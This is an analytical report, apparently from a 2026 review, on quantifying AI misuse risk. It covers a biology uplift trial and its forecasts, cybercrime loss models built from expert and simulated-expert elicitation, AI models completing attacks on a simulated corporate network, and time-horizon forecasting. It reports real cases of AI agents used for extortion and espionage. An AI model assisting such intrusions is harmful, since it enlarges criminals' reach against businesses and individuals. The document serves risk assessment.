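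Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded on one core task, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This analysis suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely. However, the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than their preregistered comparison.

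The researchers could compare AI use with performance on only one task, and participants who used AI more did not do better on it. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Forecasting the trial, and using it to forecast epidemics

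Experts on biological risk rarely find out whether their estimates are accurate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes checking such estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved problem that disagreement between groups of experts makes worse. The same difficulty affects proposals to use LLMs as simulated experts, since nobody knows which human answers the LLMs should reproduce.

Before the trial's results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them, which gave an unusual chance to check the panel's forecasts.

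| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel's median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions, but the groups are too small for firm conclusions about who forecasts better. The panel as a whole expected AI to more than double the success rate.

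The two surveys therefore contain opposite errors. Participants in the first expected AI to match the virologists years later than it did, and the panel in the second overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. In a forecast by calendar year, these errors partly cancel, because a capability that arrives sooner than expected but adds less risk than expected can leave the total risk close to the forecast. A forecast by capability level makes the second error visible, provided that somebody runs the experiment to measure how much AI helps novices.

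After the panel learned the results, 65 members answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it, and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is reasonable because the estimate includes accidents and attacks by trained people, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about those.

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate of annual outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These three points form a simple harm curve, with a trial result instead of a benchmark score on the horizontal axis. Each extra percentage point of novices who succeed adds a little over 0.02 percentage points to the estimated risk.

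The panel expected the risk of an outbreak to rise much more slowly than success in the laboratory. If AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, the panel expected the risk only to double. Someone who can complete the laboratory tasks still needs materials, a plan and the desire to kill.

A trial result separates cause from evidence better than a test score does, because random assignment shows how much of the participants' success AI caused. Estimating the risk of an epidemic from that result still takes judgement. A forecaster who hears that half of novices succeeded will also infer that AI can help with things nobody measured, so the 1.3% estimate partly reflects that inference.

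### What mid-2025 models can show about later ones

The trial shows that a model can match top virologists on a test without giving novices a large, easily detected advantage in a laboratory. Anyone who later argues that a high score implies dangerous uplift has to explain why a high score didn't clearly lead to it in 2025. The trial also measured the success rate of people without AI, which earlier forecasters had to guess.

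However, the study gives only one point on the harm curve, so it can't show how harm changes with capability. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. On one core task, the models often gave wrong technical answers, and newer models built for biology make fewer errors of that kind. People are also becoming more experienced with AI. The participants had four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of those with access never gave it an image of their work. Software that guides users or connects models to laboratory equipment could also make the same underlying model more useful.

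Progress could also be abrupt when a task has several steps. In a hypothetical example, someone with a 40% chance of completing each of three independent steps finishes all three about 6% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, they finish about 22% of the time, so a 1.5-fold improvement at each step produces a 3.4-fold improvement overall. The modest gains that Hong and colleagues found at intermediate stages might therefore be an early sign of larger gains, or they might stay modest if one step remains beyond most novices even with AI.

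The panel expected slow progress. After learning the 2025 results, its members gave a median forecast of 7% success for people with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2030 forecasts were between 8% and 15%. According to the panel's curve, such results would add little to the risk of an outbreak. But Parry and colleagues wonder whether these forecasts are too low, since AI's benchmark scores have repeatedly risen faster than most forecasters expected.

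If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that a repeat trial would need roughly 600 people, four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would also have to include trained biologists to test another of Righetti's assumptions, that AI would double the share of people with doctorates who could make a virus. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

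## How do benchmark scores become estimates of cybercrime losses?

Criminals attack computer networks every day, and victims, insurers and police record part of the cost, so a harm curve for cybercrime can start from past losses. Nobody can do this for engineered epidemics. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) built such curves for nine kinds of attack. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the study and applied its own six-step method.

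The analysts first choose the attack scenarios. They break each scenario into factors that someone could measure, estimate those factors for a world without useful AI, and pick benchmarks to serve as key risk indicators. They then ask experts how each factor would change as benchmark results improve. Finally, they combine the answers into a distribution of yearly losses. Every scenario uses the same formula:

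expected annual loss = N × F × P × D

N is the number of attackers, F is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and D is the damage per successful attack. AI could change any of the four, so the experts estimate each one at several levels of capability.

Small gains compound because the factors are multiplied together, as with the steps of a laboratory task. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, expected losses would rise about fivefold. Disagreements also compound, so if one expert's estimate of every factor is twice another's, the first expert's loss estimate will be sixteen times as high.

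### Ransomware against small businesses

The scenario that human experts worked on involves gangs of about ten experienced criminals. They break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy the firms' data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. For a world without useful AI, Murray and colleagues assume ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

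Recovery costs make up most of the $0.8 million, at $650,000 per successful attack. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom adds $165,000 per successful attack.

The data behind these figures are poor, because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often hide their losses. The team did check whether the ransoms were plausible. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. If everyone working in ransomware earned as much, total ransoms would be about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis recorded for 2024. The comparison supports the estimates of ransom income but does not test the estimates of recovery costs, which are much larger.

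The 6.4% is itself a product. The team divides an attack into steps, such as getting in, gaining control and copying data, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. An attack fails if any step fails, so

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the probability that a step succeeds given that the one before it did.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier SaferAI pilot, covered only one step, whether a criminal group could create and deploy working malware. Cybersecurity experts started from a 25% chance without AI. Their estimates rose to 30–35% with the language models of the time, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks in a benchmark. If nothing else in the formula changed, going from 25% to 40–65% would multiply expected losses by 1.6 to 2.6.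 However, only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely.

### What the experts had to imagine

The full study uses two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers linked each factor to one benchmark and told experts the hardest task that an imagined model could solve. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two.

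SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered alone again. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the figure for a world without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

Some of the disagreements in the workshop were about things that no hacking test measures. Several experts doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because newcomers to organised ransomware mainly lack trust and reputation, not technical skill. Others thought newcomers could work without the established groups. Most of the work in an attack is technical, so AI could let each gang attempt many more attacks. But gangs may not want to attack more often, because doing so attracts more police attention.

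To use the experts' answers, the analysts also had to decide which task represented the AI of late 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The analysts added these ranks to get 113, noted that the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated o3 as able to solve the fourteen easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those fourteen, along with three much harder ones, so the experts' estimates describe a model whose successes follow the difficulty ranking more closely than o3's did.

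Some factors don't fit either benchmark well. The risk model ties the size of a ransom to Cybench scores, on the reasoning that an AI system good at cryptography puzzles would help criminals encrypt files more effectively. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the nine scenarios depend on it.

### From answers to a distribution of losses

The team joins the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The benchmark results are at the top, the factors below them, and the annual loss at the bottom. When an analyst changes a benchmark result, the distributions for everything below it are recalculated. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend such networks for setting cyber thresholds.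 They think the main advantages are that analysts can combine different kinds of evidence, show their uncertainty openly, and update the result as new information arrives.

A simulation then turns each expert's answers into probability distributions. In each of many thousands of runs, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to estimate the losses. Because all the values in a run come from one expert, a pessimist's number of gangs is never combined with an optimist's success rate.

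The nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, more than nine busy people could supply. SaferAI therefore used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. It gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional biographies and asked it for estimates as each expert. It also ran the simulated experts on small-business ransomware to compare them with the humans. The table shows their results for that scenario, with the most likely value first and the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

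| Simulated experts' estimate | With the AI of late 2025 | With AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Annual loss | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

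The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two columns, but the ranges overlap almost completely. The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is far higher, so it isn't comparable with the $102 million for a world without AI, which is a simple product of best guesses. The closeness of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI had made no difference by late 2025.

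### Nine scenarios

When Murray and colleagues compared averages with averages, seven of the nine scenarios had higher expected losses with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Expected losses were higher still with AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. The largest increase at the 2025 level was for amateur criminals who trick businesses into paying false invoices, because the simulated experts thought that AI already wrote convincing personal messages. This is also one of the scenarios for which the benchmarks are least suitable, since they do not test deception.

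Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would hinder highly skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent fall therefore comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

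None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts raise the risk of getting caught. The team found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware criminals move on to larger and better-defended victims, and the evidence was mixed for attacks on infrastructure.

The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times the simulated experts'. The humans' average was also above the middle half of the outcomes simulated from their estimates,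 so a minority of very high outcomes accounts for much of it.

The human and simulated experts judged AI at different capability levels. The human experts had considered only half as many tasks, so the analysts had to represent late-2025 AI by a Cybench puzzle that the fastest human team solved in 11 minutes. For the simulated experts, they used a puzzle that took 43 minutes. The human experts predicted the larger increase even though their puzzle represented a weaker AI. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

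The estimates also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers or treating them as forecasts. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first, and published them so that other experts could say exactly which numbers they dispute.

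### A simulated network instead of separate puzzles

Cybench soon became less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran in 2025, but by July 2026 the top score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues. BountyBench, the other benchmark, was still far from saturated.

Anterola and colleagues based their own cyber threshold on a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run successive models on it. Attacking a cyber range like this is closer to a real intrusion than solving a set of puzzles, because the model has to carry out the whole attack without help.

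The counts for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI. The Institute first reported three full completions in ten runs for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and later reported six. The last column gives the exact 95% confidence interval calculated from each count.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions | Interval for the true completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
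| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for the three models between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. Ten or fifteen failed runs are too few to establish this, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time would still fail ten runs in a row about one time in nine. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of progress because it also counts how far failed runs got. However, the average for Mythos Preview probably comes from the earlier evaluation. If six of its ten runs had completed all 32 steps, an overall average of 22 would mean that the other four averaged about 7.

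### A trigger that a single run can set off

The proposed threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model's rate of full completions is distinguishable from zero. Anterola and colleagues define this as an exact lower confidence bound above zero, so that one lucky run does not trigger the safeguards.

The bound does not give that protection. For one completion in ten runs, the lower bound is the rate p at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of completing the attack at least once:

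1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025

The solution is about 0.25%, which is above zero. One completion in a thousand runs would give a smaller bound that is still above zero, and no completions would give a bound of exactly zero. The rule therefore requires only at least one completion.

This rule is defensible because a single success proves that the model can carry out the whole attack, but its strictness depends on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 1% would set off the trigger in about 10% of ten-run tests and 63% of hundred-run tests. The true success rate that gives a model a 50% chance of setting off the trigger falls from 6.7% with ten runs to 0.7% with a hundred.

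Anterola and colleagues preferred this rule to a fixed rate such as 5% because they would have had to justify the 5%. But choosing the number of runs implicitly sets a similar figure. They say evaluators must fix the number in advance, which stops a company from changing it after seeing the results, but they do not propose one. A rule that did guard against luck might require the lower bound to exceed 5%. In ten runs, that would take three completions, so Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold and GPT-5.5 would not.

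The threshold also needs a token budget, a limit on how much text the model may read and write during an attempt. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on the range by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with a billion. Without a stated budget, two laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, and a company could keep its model below the threshold by giving it too few tokens. The comparison in the table above is unequal because GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens and the other models had 100 million.

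A fixed budget of 100 million tokens makes tests comparable, but a well-funded criminal group could pay for far more. As tokens get cheaper, ordinary criminals could too, so the same test result would come to represent a greater danger.

### From $500 billion to $68 billion

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how much harm such a model would add. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI does $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This estimate comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. The total therefore includes the cost of defences as well as direct losses, but leaves out harm such as stolen intellectual property.

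They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to sabotage of infrastructure. For each type, the harm that AI adds is

extra harm = q × N₀ × P × H

where N₀ is the number of attempts without AI, q is the number of additional attempts as a fraction of N₀, P is the success rate of those additional attempts, and H is the damage per success. For phishing and account theft, they assume 80 million attempts a year, 20% more with AI, a 12% success rate for the extra ones, and $10,000 per success. The extra harm comes to $19.2 billion. Across all ten types, a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to the public, would add $67.9 billion a year.

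The result on the simulated network enters only two of the ten rows, the ones for attacks on large companies. With the paper's other inputs held fixed, its harm curve is a straight line:

extra harm ≈ $49.9 billion + $30 billion × p

where p is the share of runs in which the model completes the attack. GPT-5.5, at 20%, would add $55.9 billion, and a model that never finished would add $49.9 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the harm attributed to Mythos Preview therefore does not depend on the capability that the index measures. It comes from crimes such as phishing, which weaker models can already assist. Anterola and colleagues accept that their trigger does not follow from the dollar figures, and defend it on the ground that full completions mark a new kind of ability.

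The part that depends on p is also uncertain. Multiplying probabilities for each step of an attack, mostly borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware model, gave an 8.4% chance of success against a large company, compared with 60% on the range. The paper presents this sevenfold gap as an open question and uses the 60%. With 8.4%, the total would be about $52 billion.

The total depends heavily on how a company releases the model. The table gives the values Anterola and colleagues chose for their exposure factor s and the extra harm resulting from each.

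| Form of release | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 for the least skilled attackers, 0.45 for the most skilled | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users | 0.001 for the least skilled, 0.09 for the most skilled | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

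Like the exposure factors, the attack volumes and success rates are guesses. The team chose the values in the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, so the rows are not independent estimates. Public access would still add over $1 billion a year, the paper's threshold for catastrophic harm, if the true baseline were only $100 billion or if better defences cancelled all of the extra low-skill crime. The conclusion about vetted access is much more sensitive to errors. If vetting let through 2% of the harm from the two least skilled groups of attackers, instead of the assumed 0.1% to 0.5%, the extra harm would be about $1.2 billion, which is also above the threshold.

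The estimate may also be too low. It counts only additional attacks and assumes that existing attackers succeed no more often than before. If existing attackers in the three less skilled groups also reached the success rates assumed for the additional attacks, the paper's inputs would give about $164 billion instead of $68 billion. If AI systems could run attacks by themselves, the number of attempts might also no longer depend on the number of criminals.

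One comparison suggests that the baseline for ransomware is too high. The ten rows include $55 billion for ransomware against smaller firms and $100 billion for ransomware and similar takeovers of large ones. Recorded ransom payments in 2024 totalled $813 million. In SaferAI's model, the total damage from an attack is about five times the expected ransom, which would imply about $4 billion in damage. The two rows together are almost forty times that amount, and unrecorded payments, spending on defence and higher recovery costs at large companies would explain only some of the difference.

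### Would recorded losses show the rise?

In SaferAI's earlier methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say analysts should review a model if it predicts ten times the damage but yearly estimates show no effect. A tenfold rise would be easy to notice, but Anterola and colleagues predict a rise of only about 14%, or $67.9 billion on top of $500 billion.

Uncertainty about the $500 billion baseline doesn't affect the formula's estimate of the proportional rise for each type of attack. The baseline cancels out, leaving q × P divided by the success rate without AI. Similarly, a survey that missed nine-tenths of all cybercrime could still detect a 14% rise if it missed the same share every year.

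The larger problem is that recorded losses vary so much from year to year. In the security company Sophos's surveys of thousands of organisations, the average cost of recovering from ransomware rose from $1.8 million in 2023 to $2.7 million in 2024, then fell to $1.5 million in 2025. Swings this large would hide a change of 14%.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024, only about 3% of the $500 billion baseline. If recorded losses rose by the predicted percentage, they would increase by about $2.3 billion. A change in how many victims complain, or a few unusually large frauds, could produce the same increase without any contribution from AI.

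The losses of 2025 and 2026 are also an imperfect test because the $67.9 billion estimate assumes a full year of unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026 with safeguards. Using the paper's factors for filtered access, a model of that ability would add about $33 billion over a full year, or under 7% of the baseline. A model with no completions would add about $29 billion, so most of the predicted rise should have begun before 2026. Even if the prediction were correct, the rise might therefore not show up in a comparison of 2026 with 2025.

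Individual cases show that criminals use AI. Jackson and colleagues describe an attacker with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in 2025. Later that year, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a state-sponsored espionage campaign. These cases make it likely that AI gives attackers at least some help, but we cannot tell from them how many of the attacks would have happened without it.

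Comparing losses by type of crime would be a better test than tracking the total. The inputs of Anterola and colleagues imply that an AI model at the level of Mythos Preview, open to the public, would raise losses from phishing and account theft by 24%, and losses from the most sophisticated attacks by less than 1%. If the same surveys had measured both for years, and phishing losses grew much faster than the others after capable AI models became widely available, that would be evidence for the loss model whatever the true baseline. Insurers and incident-response firms already hold some of the necessary records.

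## How is an indexed projection turned back into dates?

A finance ministry that accepts an estimate of the damage from AI at a given capability level still has to decide which year to budget for. To do that, it needs to know how far today's best models are from that level and how fast models are improving.

years until the threshold = (threshold level − present level) / progress per year

The division works only on a scale where progress adds a roughly constant amount each year. Compute and time horizons grow exponentially, so forecasters count them in orders of magnitude or doublings.

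Suppose a dangerous capability needs a thousand times more training compute than anyone has used so far, or 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it gains 0.70 OOMs a year and reaches the threshold in about 4.3 years. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it gains 0.40 OOMs a year and takes about 7.5 years. The distance to the threshold is also uncertain, and the two errors can reinforce each other. A threshold 2 OOMs away would take 2.9 years at the faster rate, and one 4 OOMs away would take 10 years at the slower rate. Forecasters can account for both uncertainties by drawing a distance and a rate at random from their probability distributions, dividing the distance by the rate, and repeating this thousands of times to get a probability for each year.

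To get from threshold dates to a forecast of damage in a particular year, forecasters weight the damage at each level by the chance of being at that level in that year. On the harm curve that Ana and Ben shared, extra damage is $1 billion a year at level 1 and $10 billion at level 2. Someone who accepts the curve and sees a 40% chance of level 2 by 2030, and a 60% chance of still being at level 1, would forecast 0.4 × $10 billion + 0.6 × $1 billion, or $4.6 billion, for that year. This average is useful for comparing costs and benefits, but the ministry should plan for damage near $1 billion or near $10 billion, because the curve has no outcomes in between.

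### Counting doublings of the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues worried about a time horizon of one month (167 working hours). That is about 3.4 doublings above 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR could measure reliably in May 2026. In January, METR published doubling times for three periods, which give very different dates for reaching one month.

| Period | Doubling time | Data | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
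|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | New 228-task suite, with older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | New suite only | 15 months (12 to 18) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | New suite only, with the fewest models | 10 months |

The slowest rate agrees with the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues first reported. They also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. The faster rates depend partly on the choice of tasks. On METR's older suite, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Two versions of GPT-4 had shorter horizons on the new suite, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had longer ones, which made the trend line steeper. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

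Some of the recent speed may come from the time-horizon scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small improvement in that range can double a model's time horizon several times. Models crossed most of the range in 2024 and early 2025, between GPT-4o at about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 followed nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 320 minutes, or about one doubling every 113 days.

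Two models are too few to establish a rate, but forecasters with more data arrived at a similar one. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, settled on a doubling time of 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland settled on 4.5. Both had previously assumed 5.5. At the new rates, models would go from 16 hours to a working month in 14 or 15 months.

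*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same data, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute budget only while it is a small part of that budget.

The starting point can matter as much as the rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date of the one-month horizon by 3.5 months at the fastest rate and nearly 8 at the slowest.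 ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon are an extreme case of how the starting value changes the projected date. If horizons double every 89 days, the trend takes 11 months to reach a horizon of one working month from 11.3 hours, and less than 4 months from 71 hours. The third reading, 270 hours, is already longer than a working month.

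### If compute grows more slowly

All these dates extend an exponential trend. METR defends that choice by arguing that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that horizons had shown no sign of slowing. But compute also grew exponentially over those years, and no company can keep multiplying its spending forever. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how a slowdown in compute would affect the trend.

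They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and that improvements may get harder to find. Under these assumptions, algorithms can keep improving by the same percentage each year only if the compute for experiments also keeps growing by a steady percentage. If a company splits its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, progress from training compute and progress from better algorithms both depend on how fast the total grows.

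Horizons and compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. Given the assumptions, Whitfill and colleagues show that this is possible only if one rate is proportional to the other:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

When growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, such as orders of magnitude (OOMs) or doublings per year, halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. OpenAI's horizons and research compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so a tenfold increase in one went with about a tenfold increase in the other. At that ratio, raising the horizon from 16 hours to 167 requires about 1 OOM more research compute. That takes two years if compute grows fast enough to double the horizon every seven months, and five years if compute grows by only 0.2 OOMs a year.

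Under the rule, the time horizon should rise as a fixed power of training compute when algorithms stay the same, which would appear as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose members differ in compute but share their training methods. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for Meta having trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text.

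The slope implies that ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, found a fivefold increase across a mixture of models and a 3.2-fold increase across four GPT models. Its figures are higher because newer models had better algorithms as well as more compute. The straight line spans about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two model families and flattens slightly at the top, so Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the test as decisive.

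The forecast reconstructs OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, it uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The table compares the resulting dates with those from a simple extension of the trend.

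| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% success | 2 years |
| One month, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month, 80% success | 7 years |
| One week, 50% success, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because more of the progress toward them remains when compute growth slows. The last row assumes the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, which lengthens the delay from 2 years to 7. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If compute growth halves while a company keeps hiring at OpenAI's past rate, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

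OpenAI's reported spending plans have grown since 2025. In the model, this shortens the delays, but by less than one might expect from the headline sums, because the horizon's growth depends on how fast compute grows rather than how much there is. If OpenAI doubled its planned compute for every year, it would make a one-time gain of 0.3 OOMs. If compute were growing by 0.2 OOMs a year by then, that gain would bring later milestones forward by a year and a half. To remove the delays altogether, OpenAI would have to keep multiplying its compute at the old rate after 2028.

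Horizons have also grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend that the forecast extended. If the best models reached 16 hours in spring 2026, even doubling every 196 days would take them to a working month in early 2028, about when compute growth was expected to slow. A slowdown that late would hardly delay the one-month horizon at 50% success, though it could still delay longer horizons and those at higher success rates by years.

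### Risk per order of magnitude

Slower scaling also changes how a given amount of danger falls across the years. Suppose that each further OOM of training compute carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, because it brings abilities that nobody has had to deal with before. The risk in any year is then

annual risk = 1 − 0.9^(OOMs gained that year)

The annual risk is about 7% when compute grows fivefold (0.70 OOMs) a year, and about 2% when it grows by 0.2 OOMs a year. Four years of fast scaling would carry a 25% risk, which would take fourteen years to accumulate at the slower rate. Most of the risk therefore falls in the few years of fast scaling, even though each OOM is equally dangerous. Someone who expects compute growth to slow after 2028 should also expect the annual risk to fall then.

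How far the annual risk falls when compute growth slows depends on whether the 10% risk per OOM applies to raw or effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which adds 0.54 OOMs a year to the growth in raw compute. If the 10% applies to effective compute, the annual risk during fast scaling is about 12%. If compute growth then slows to 0.2 OOMs a year while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the risk falls only to 7.5%. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as their model implies, the risk falls to under 4%.

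The formula suits dangers that appear when the world reaches a new level, but not the epidemic and cybercrime estimates, which give harm per year at a fixed level. Criminals would go on using a capable model after progress stopped, so halting at that level would keep the harm from rising but would not end it. Spreading the risk evenly is also only a convenient assumption. Nobody has measured the risk of the next OOM, and a forecaster who thinks the danger starts at a particular capability should put most of the risk at that point.

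### Three anchors for one milestone

The AI Futures Project forecasts the date of a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its model measures progress in effective compute, so the forecasters first have to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. At first they inferred this from the time horizon alone, but they grew unhappy with that method because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, and people disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. In August 2026 they added two more anchors, coding uplift and revenue.

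Coding uplift is the number of times faster that engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, which they expect to grow roughly exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The weak point is the estimate of present uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives 33 months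 and starting from 4 gives 13.

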